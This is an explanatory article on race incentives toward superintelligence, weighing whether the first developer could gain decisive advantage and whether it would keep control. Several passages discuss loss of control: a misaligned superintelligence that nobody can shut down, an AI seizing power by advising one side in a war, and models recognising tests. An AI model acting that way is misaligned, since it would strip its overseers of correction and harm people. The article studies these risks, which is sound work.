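# Race incentives in frontier AI: why the first developer of superintelligence might gain power that it does not keep

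## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Race incentives in artificial intelligence (AI) are the pressures that lead a company or a government to build powerful AI faster than it would if it had no rivals. They are strongest for frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable systems of their time. Part of the pressure is commercial, because customers and investors go to whoever has the better product. The rest comes from the belief, held by many people in AI companies and governments, that whoever first builds an AI far more capable than humans could dominate everyone else. On that view, a developer that comes second could be dominated by the winner as well as lose business.

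Opponents of racing often grant this belief, at least for the sake of argument, and dispute what follows from it. Their argument runs like this:

1. The first superintelligence could give its developer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world.
2. The developer holds that power only while the system obeys.
3. The system may not obey.
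4. Racing makes disobedience more likely, because it leaves less time and money for safety.
5. So the racers may be competing for something that the winner does not keep.

The conclusion is about probability. The five steps don't prove that a race must end badly, and someone who puts the chance of disobedience at one in a thousand could accept all of them and keep racing with a fairly clear conscience.

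### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building such systems, defines superintelligence more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI research is itself cognitive work. AI that does it well could build better AI, which could then build even better AI. This process is called an intelligence explosion.

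As of December 2026, no developer has built a superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), AI coding agents already play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems. The most capable models can often tell when people are testing them. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here, but experts in a large 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.

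The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, who examined the case for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition: "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A country can be far stronger than its opponent and still fall short of this, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 may not have been enough. In Katja Grace's online reading group on the book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one member thought that a quick attack on Soviet cities could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from the German invasion and would have recovered from that too.

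People who favour racing tend to use milder words. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of its rival OpenAI, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. They don't seem quite equivalent, because a country could be sure of winning any war and still be unable to dictate how the rest of the world lives. A lead is weaker still, since it is only how far one developer is ahead of the next, in time or in capability. Much of the disagreement about the first step is over whether a lead of months or a few years could turn into domination.

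Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developer meant it to have. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. Operators who can still switch off a misaligned system can work on repairing it. If nobody can switch off a system but it pursues its developer's goals, the developer's plans stay intact for as long as it keeps doing so. The developer that wins the race loses the power it gained if its system has other goals and nobody can stop it. Rendall and colleagues stress that such a system could harm people as a by-product rather than out of malice, for example by consuming resources that they need.

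A race is a contest in which each developer's pace depends on its fear, whether or not it is correct, that another will finish first. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to try if American talk of a race takes hold. A race is said to reduce caution, which here means the time and money a developer spends on safety and its willingness to stop. Frontier developers commit to some of this caution in safety frameworks, their published rules on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them.

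### Two bakeries on a Sunday

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can describe races compactly. Suppose two bakeries are on the same street and both owners would like Sundays off. If both close, both owners rest and neither loses customers. If only one opens, it takes trade from the other. If both open, they split the Sunday trade and neither owner rests. The table gives made-up values for the first bakery, and the same values apply to the second with the roles reversed.

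| | Second bakery closes | Second bakery opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First bakery closes** | 3 | 0 |
| **First bakery opens** | 4 | 1 |

The first owner does better by opening whatever the second does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the second doesn't open, and 1 instead of 0 if the second does. The same is true for the second owner, so both open and each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if neither had opened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Both opening is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

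Now suppose that few people buy bread on Sundays, so opening alone is worth 2 instead of 4. An owner who expects the other to close will close too, since 3 beats 2. An owner who expects the other to open will still open, for fear of losing regular customers. The game now has two Nash equilibria, both closed and both open, and the owners' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. This is a coordination game, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. Some authors call this form a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

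The two games differ only in the value of opening alone. For AI developers, the equivalent is the value of finishing first, and the five-step argument is in effect that they have set this value too high. Bakers can look up their takings, but nobody has ever won a race to superintelligence, so two rival developers may disagree about the value of finishing first and believe they are in different games.

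### Who disputes which step

Aschenbrenner gives perhaps the most forceful defence of the first step in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and that a lead of months might be enough if an intelligence explosion is fast. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the intelligence explosion itself. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position in Grace's reading group, arguing that very fast and surprising change would bring a decisive advantage but seeing little reason to think AI exceptional otherwise.

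Hardly anyone disputes that the developer's power depends on the system obeying it, which is nearly true by definition. People still debate what else could end that power. Espionage could make any advantage short-lived, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and others have argued.

People disagree more about whether the system would disobey than about any other part of the argument. MIRI holds that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses no existential risk. Others, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, are more hopeful and suggest that a superintelligence might come to hold the values people would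 hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Even that would not secure power for the winner, since a machine with impartial values has no special reason to serve the company or country that built it.

The two camps agree more than they seem to about the effect of racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would cut the time available for alignment research and draw money away from it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner agrees that a neck-and-neck race would leave no margin for safety, and concludes that the United States must get well ahead so that it can use part of its lead for alignment, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. They disagree about whether a country can build such a lead without provoking the close race both fear.

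Some writers defend the conclusion from the racers' own premises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the two assumptions that motivate a race also make it catastrophically dangerous. These are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that has it, and that states know this. In *The Leopold Model*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz found that they both expected everyone to lose by default if developers push ahead without solving alignment. Aschenbrenner still favors racing because he thinks that doing it well improves the odds and sees no better alternative, while Mowshowitz thinks the plan is too likely to doom humanity to be worth following.

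It is possible, then, to accept that the winner may not keep the prize and still want to race, usually because one expects the rival to race anyway. Mateusz helps to show how much such a position has to assume, by splitting the American case for racing into four theses:

- An AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle.
- It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to have that advantage.
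- The United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- Building it is the best American bet even if rivals react with hostility.

One can believe the first three and reject the last. All four are about what states can do to each other. They rest on the premise that the AI would do as Washington told it, and the five-step argument is against that premise.

### A short history of the idea

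The statistician I. J. Good stated that premise as an explicit condition half a century earlier. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and reasoned that it could design still better machines. It would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often cut the quotation before that condition, as Gizmodo does in an article on superintelligence. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the full sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

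Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the idea its modern form in 2014, warning that one project might advance so fast that its competitors never catch up. The idea had reached heads of state by September 2017, when Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils at the start of the school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) also reported that Putin called a monopoly strongly undesirable and promised to share Russian know-how if Russia came to lead, although the line is famous as a threat. Meyer added that the power might go to the AI itself.

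Talk of an "AI race" in those years could mean little more than economic competition. Mateusz dates the rise of the stronger version, a race for domination, to 2024, and says Aschenbrenner's essays and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* did the most to spread it. That same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had cited no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions. Mateusz warns that following the recommendation could start the race it was meant to answer.

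On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that the AI industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Donald Trump told reporters the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also thought that winning would help to deal with the risks, which reverses the fourth step of the argument. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied to the executives that they set the pace themselves and were free to agree not to build superintelligence.

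*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies called the executives' fears overblown or self-serving. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over such fears, described the work there as building a mind "without understanding what it wants" and hoped Chinese developers would agree to a mutual slowdown. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports that Trump said on 22 September that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader.

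## How could being first give one developer power over everyone else?

People who expect the first superintelligence to bring dominance see three ways this could happen. The developer could use AI to improve AI until nobody can catch up. The state behind the developer could build weapons that defeat every other military. Or the developer's home economy could grow so large that rivals cannot afford to compete. These routes overlap, and both weapons and wealth usually depend on getting ahead in research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes a national race to build superintelligence, predicts that a national project to do so would by default automate the development of AI and then of the other technologies needed for a decisive strategic advantage.

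### How a lead in research widens

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both progress at the same pace. The leader then builds an AI that can do AI research and runs many copies of it, which makes its research four times as fast. The follower needs another six months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace. The table shows progress in months of work at the old pace, starting from the level at which AI can take over the research.

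| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | −3 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 |

The gap stops growing after month six because the follower has now automated its own research and also runs at four times the old pace. The follower is still six months behind, but the two systems now differ by as much as systems built two years apart used to. A single speed-up therefore widens the gap only until the follower achieves the same speed-up. For the gap to keep growing, the leader has to keep accelerating, as it would in an intelligence explosion. It might, for example, have reached ten times the old pace by the time the follower reaches four times.

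A fourfold speed-up is in the middle of the range that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025. They thought automating AI research could plausibly make software progress three to six times faster, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. They estimated that "effective compute", the computing power that older methods would need to get the same result, had recently been doubling roughly every six months. Automation would cut the doubling time to one or two months. On these figures, the leader's software advantage over the follower in the example is initially equivalent to doubling its computing power, and six months later to multiplying it by sixteen.

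The estimate is for a future in which AI has taken over the research, not for today's coding agents, and it covers only software. According to Sytsma's sources, building a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years. If a leader's AI produces good ideas faster than the leader can get chips to test them, the leader may not reach a fourfold speed-up.

Gradual progress might also let one developer dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued this by analogy with historical cases. He later said the argument contained a big mistake, but the toy model in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* helps show why a lead in hoarded ideas matters more when fewer ideas are published. In the model, a project's pace is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and it can share or hoard each new idea. Suppose the leader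 hoards 100 ideas and its rival 10. If both can also use 1,000 published ideas, the leader has 1,100 to the rival's 1,010 and works about 9% faster. If there are only 10 published ideas, the leader has 110 to the rival's 20 and works more than five times as fast.

### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a rough test for whether the leader will end up alone. It compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives Bostrom's three categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the leader reaches superintelligence before its nearest rival begins its own takeoff. If it is much longer, several projects go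 through takeoff at the same time. According to the same review, a rapid takeoff could happen inside a laboratory, where outsiders would see little of it until the developer deployed the result.

To judge how long leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. The shortest gap was about a month, for human spaceflight, and the longest was about five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter gives the typical gap as a few months to a few years. One project would therefore almost certainly be on its own if the takeoff took days, but almost certainly not if it took decades.

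Comparing the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff is too crude for takeoffs of moderate length, because a rival can start its takeoff before the leader finishes and still end up hopelessly behind. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the lead is six months. The AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and only three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader therefore has a superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover.

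The shape of the growth curve matters here as much as its length. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

speed of improvement = effort and skill applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

If the AI does all the work of improving itself and the difficulty stays constant, its capability grows exponentially, and a rival on the same curve stays at a fixed fraction of the leader's level. With a doubling time of six months, a rival six months behind always has half the leader's capability. If improvement gets easier as the AI gets better, the fraction shrinks. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover takes seven and a half months, and just under 18 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at that point. A rival six months behind on the same curve would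 then be less than four times as capable as at the crossover.

Bostrom acknowledges that no real system could follow this curve for long, because it would run into the physical limits of computing. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that growth might be exponential at first and logarithmic later. The follower would then close the gap as the leader faced diminishing returns, and even a large gap may be useful only if it lasts for some time. The gap could also widen first and then narrow. In that case, a leader that wants lasting dominance has to use its lead before it disappears.

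In Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano roughly estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce only about a tenth of today's world output of roughly $100 trillion. Another member replied that a project could dominate without half the world economy if it could beat the world's armies. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the project smaller than those armies. He thought such jumps conceivable but unlikely. A project that spends $100 billion a year, however, would need to become only a hundred times more productive to produce a tenth of today's world output. Christiano also said that if AI research suddenly became by far the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with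 90%.

All of this assumes that the leader keeps its best systems to itself. Christiano expected small groups to sell or lease new technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. Grace pointed out that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many different customers controlled the copies. An AI company is under some pressure to sell, because if it hoards its best model, it gives up income it could have spent on training the next one. A government project would be under less pressure to sell.

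### From research to weapons

Aschenbrenner's military argument in *Situational Awareness* starts with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights, all of which Iraq could have imagined.

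According to this argument, a state with superintelligence could build up such a lead quickly because billions of automated scientists and engineers might complete a century of military development in less than a decade. That is at least ten years of progress per year, so a state two or three years ahead would have weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced than those of a rival still working at the old pace. The lead widens for the same reason as in the research example, but the multiplier is larger.

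But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country that has them can lose a conventional war and still destroy its enemy's cities. *The Manhattan Trap* sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage: superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks it could meet both. Better sensors and analysis would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected, then locate and sabotage the remaining weapons. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every surviving missile. Aschenbrenner suggests that with a lead of only a few months, superhuman hacking might shut down the opposing military, or smaller drone swarms and engineered diseases might force it to give in.

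The plan has to work almost perfectly. Aschenbrenner mentions an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped 99%. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same success rate would have let three through. Katzke and Futerman observe that even if the United States could win an all-out war with China, it might not be willing to lose one major city to do so. The attacker would also need to know beforehand that the strike would succeed against submarines, launchers and silos at the same time, but nobody can rehearse that against the real enemy.

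It also has to work quickly, which is difficult because someone must build and test the weapons. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that no amount of intelligence removes the time that physical experiments take. Passive observation leaves many hypotheses open, and choosing between them requires specialised equipment and specially arranged conditions. People who expect very fast progress value superintelligence because so much remains unknown, but the paper argues that this is also why even a superintelligence would have to wait for results.

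Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down but argues that a decisive advantage needs no godlike advances. This seems reasonable for drones and interceptors, which already exist and mostly need better designs and more factories. It is less convincing for tracking every submarine in the ocean, which physical limits may prevent. Hacking needs the least physical work, but an attacker could hardly be certain that it had reached every weapon. The strike could also fail if rivals protected their deterrents or attacked first. Theft could wipe out the lead, and Aschenbrenner warned that China would be able to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories tightened their security very soon.

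Even if the strike succeeds, the winner still has to turn military superiority into control. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently resisted most attempts at contact. No industrial country has managed to impose its will on them by means it would find morally acceptable. Mateusz admits that nobody has much to gain from trying, which weakens the comparison. Still, Mateusz finds that most advocates of racing say little about how the United States would get from superiority to control.

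Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of gaining an advantage through propaganda and superhuman persuasion, without any attack. A member of Grace's reading group brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of their success. Kokotajlo answered with a scenario in which the AI, rather than its developer, gains power. It could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a world war and being in charge when the war ended.

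### Growing too rich to catch

Aschenbrenner expects economic dominance to accompany military dominance. Once robots can build robot factories, the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year. If it grew 30% a year while its rivals grew 3%, its size relative to theirs would increase about tenfold in a decade.

Sytsma examines this route on its own, without assuming any superweapon. The report defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which an early lead feeds on itself so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in any useful amount of time. Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

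- the technology gap, or how much better the leader's AI is;
- the deployment gap, or how much more the leader's economy uses it;
- the hardware gap, or how much more equipment the leader has to run it on;
- a capital gap, covering other productive assets, which matters when investment is slow to respond.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means parity, and adding two gaps multiplies their ratios. In the simplest case, if the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and its use of AI gives it twice as much effective labour, its income is four times the follower's.

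The leader gets a temporary head start, after which everything depends on feedback. As long as there is enough hardware, two equations describe what happens (the letters here are simpler than Sytsma's):

change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − s × deployment gap

The number b measures how much developers learn from people using their AI, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The number s represents saturation and imitation, which shrink the deployment gap. The sign of a matters most. It is negative if knowledge leaks to the follower faster than the leader can exploit it, and positive if better AI helps build better AI.

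There are two ways for the gaps to run away. If a is positive, the technology gap feeds itself, and Sytsma counts this as an intelligence explosion. If a is negative, let d be its size, the strength of diffusion. The gaps still grow without limit when

b × c > d × s

which means that learning and deployment reinforce each other more strongly than diffusion and saturation hold them back. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. In one illustration b and c are both 0.9 while d and s are both 0.2, so that 0.81 easily beats 0.04 and the leader pulls away even though its technology keeps leaking. In another, called the scaling wall, b is 0.05, c is 0.1, and d and s are 0.25. Then 0.005 loses to 0.0625 and the two economies drift back together.

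In practice, the leader soon runs short of chips, data centres or electricity as use of its AI grows. This slows it down and sometimes stops the gap from growing. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, which allows wider use and so brings more learning, better technology and more income to reinvest. If the follower can't afford to match this spending, the shortage protects the leader by holding the follower back. Sytsma varies the strength of this reinvestment loop from about today's level, a few tenths of a percent of world output, up to the 10% that a country might spend in wartime.

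Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs also varied how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment responds | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
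|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Across all the scenarios, between 20% and 24% of runs converge and between 39% and 62% reach the hundredfold gap. A longer head start hardly changes whether the gap grows, but it makes extreme outcomes more common. With a hundredfold gap, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire national income on it every year.

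Of the runs that reach the hundredfold gap, 96% include an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop accounts for 80 of the remaining runs and the flywheel alone for two. Runs with an explosion take about ten years on average to reach the gap, far longer than the months or few years in Aschenbrenner's military scenario. They are also much harder to stop than runs without one. Sytsma tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an explosion, but only 12% of those with one.

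These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't forecasts. The range that matters most is the one for a, which runs from −0.3 to 0.5. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs contained a self-feeding technology gap from the start, and in this model every such run diverges. Among the other 1,500 or so, somewhat more than half converged and only about one in twenty reached the hundredfold gap. For someone who doubts that AI can speed up its own development, the same simulations are therefore mild evidence against economic dominance.

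The upper limit of 0.5 is itself largely a judgement. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's figures, taking a fourfold speed-up and a current growth rate of software progress of 1.4 a year. The calculation then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

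If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the result would be about 0.1. There is some evidence for the half, but the quarter is close to a guess, because no developer has yet automated its research and seen how fast the others catch up.

A decisive economic advantage is also not enough for domination. Sytsma says it doesn't imply the power to coerce anyone, and leaves open whether wealth would turn into political or military control. To dominate its rivals, a very rich leader would also have to gain military power over them, or they would have to prefer a share of its wealth to their independence.

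Some of the model's simplifications matter less than one might expect. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, but Sytsma shows that runaway gaps remain possible without this assumption. It also keeps the strength of each feedback constant. If followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, the gap would stop growing at some point, though possibly a very distant one. The assumption that most favours the leader is that every AI system does what its operators intend for the full 20 years. By the time the leader is a hundred times richer than its rival, AI is doing nearly all the work in the leader's economy, so its income lasts only as long as those systems keep working for it.

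## Could rivals catch up, steal the system or attack before the lead pays off?

A lead brings dominance only if it lasts until the leader has turned it into weapons, wealth or far better AI. Rivals can cut it short by reaching the same level independently, copying or stealing what the leader has built, or attacking before the leader is ready. How much time they have depends on the size of the lead, and in 2026 most leads are months long.

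### How long today's leads are

The leader among the American companies can change within weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines test results into one score and tracks who holds the record. OpenAI held it from September 2024, when it released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, until 31 March 2025, when Google DeepMind took it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI took it back with o3 sixteen days later. Anthropic has since joined them, with its Claude Fable in the top two of a July 2026 ranking, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026).

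Sixteen days would hardly matter in a war. But Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War was about countries, and there the gap is wider. Epoch AI calculates that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than 14. Other estimates from 2026 are similar:

- In April CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.
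- The UK's AI Security Institute looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NDTV reported that the best Chinese ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.
- In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

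A rival can be close to the leader in everyday use and still be much further behind in the skills that matter for disabling a military. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking of text models while costing 40% less. But America still led in hacking, where British and American government testers found K3 well below the newest frontier models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Amodei had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026).

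The estimated lag in months also depends on how one measures it. In October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at about 3%, but even a small difference in scores can take months to close. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so the follower's score rarely equals any score the leader has had. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, one can compare the follower with the leader's model that scored just above it, with the one that scored just below it, or with a smooth line drawn through all the leader's scores, and each method gives a different lag.

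A lag of the same length can also represent a larger gap in capability than it used to. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The top score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take seven months. The counting method may explain some of the mismatch. The leading developers may also have sped up, so that they now gain as much capability in four months as they used to in seven.

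These comparisons cover released models, so a developer that keeps its best system private has a longer lead than public rankings show. Even so, by Bostrom's test, a country with a seven-month lead would be alone in having superintelligence only if the takeoff lasted less than seven months or its AI moved well ahead of its rivals very early.

### Copying and theft

Followers stay close partly because they learn from the leader. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part comes from smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the use of American models. If it is large, an American company that speeds up also speeds up its Chinese followers,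 and its lead grows less than its own progress would suggest.

A developer can copy a rival's model through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions, recording the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. This doesn't require the rival's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. In July 2026 Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were closing the gap quickly by doing this without permission (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies and was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so it had an interest in making this claim. More cautiously, tilmanr and Schaeffer call the influence of distillation "plausibly significant".

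The crackdown on distillation could show how much Chinese developers depend on it. If their models lose ground without access to American models' answers, then distillation accounted for much of their progress. But Ahmed also lists export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, and it will be hard to tell the effects apart.

Distillation only works on a model that the imitator can query, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best system private. Rivals can still keep up by repeating published research or starting from an open-weight model. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights eleven days after the model's release, which would put everyone with enough computing power at most a short distance behind Moonshot.

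Theft of weights is more drastic because the thief gets the whole system, even if the owner hasn't released it. In the earlier example, three months after automating its research, the leader is the equivalent of 15 months ahead. If the rival steals the leader's model at that point and has as many chips to run it on, the gap falls to roughly zero. If the rival has fewer chips, it will run fewer copies and start to fall behind again. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the possibility that a shortage of computing power might keep China uncompetitive even with the same models.

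*The Manhattan Trap* argues that perfect security against theft is impossible because insiders make mistakes, change their minds, take bribes or give in to extortion. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The argument rests on human weakness and precedent rather than a known theft of a frontier model, but the precedent is strong because few projects have had tighter security. Katzke and Futerman add that strict surveillance may put off talented researchers, and that moving a project into a few guarded sites makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

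### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

If copying and theft fail and one state gets far ahead, it would still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, according to James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still has not been able even to halt North Korea's weapons programme.

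Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger side. If he is right, the kind of economic dominance in RAND's growth model would not give the richer state control over a nuclear-armed one either.

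Aschenbrenner's solution is a disarming first strike backed by missile defences, but Fearon expects the rival to find a response to each part. The table gives some of Fearon's examples.

| What the leader might try | How a nuclear rival could respond |
|---|---|
| Hack the systems that control the weapons | Disconnect them from outside networks and combine encryption with printed tables of random codes |
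| Track submarines in the ocean | Put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai |
| Locate every mobile launcher | Add decoys and other means of deception |
| Shoot down every missile | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or hide small bombs in the leader's country beforehand |

Some of these responses rest on limits that intelligence can't remove. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI that can't see the coin can't predict the route. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be intractable for any computer. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he remarks that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case.

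Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were once inconceivable, and biological warfare is now a real danger. They borrow a comparison from Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh to suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

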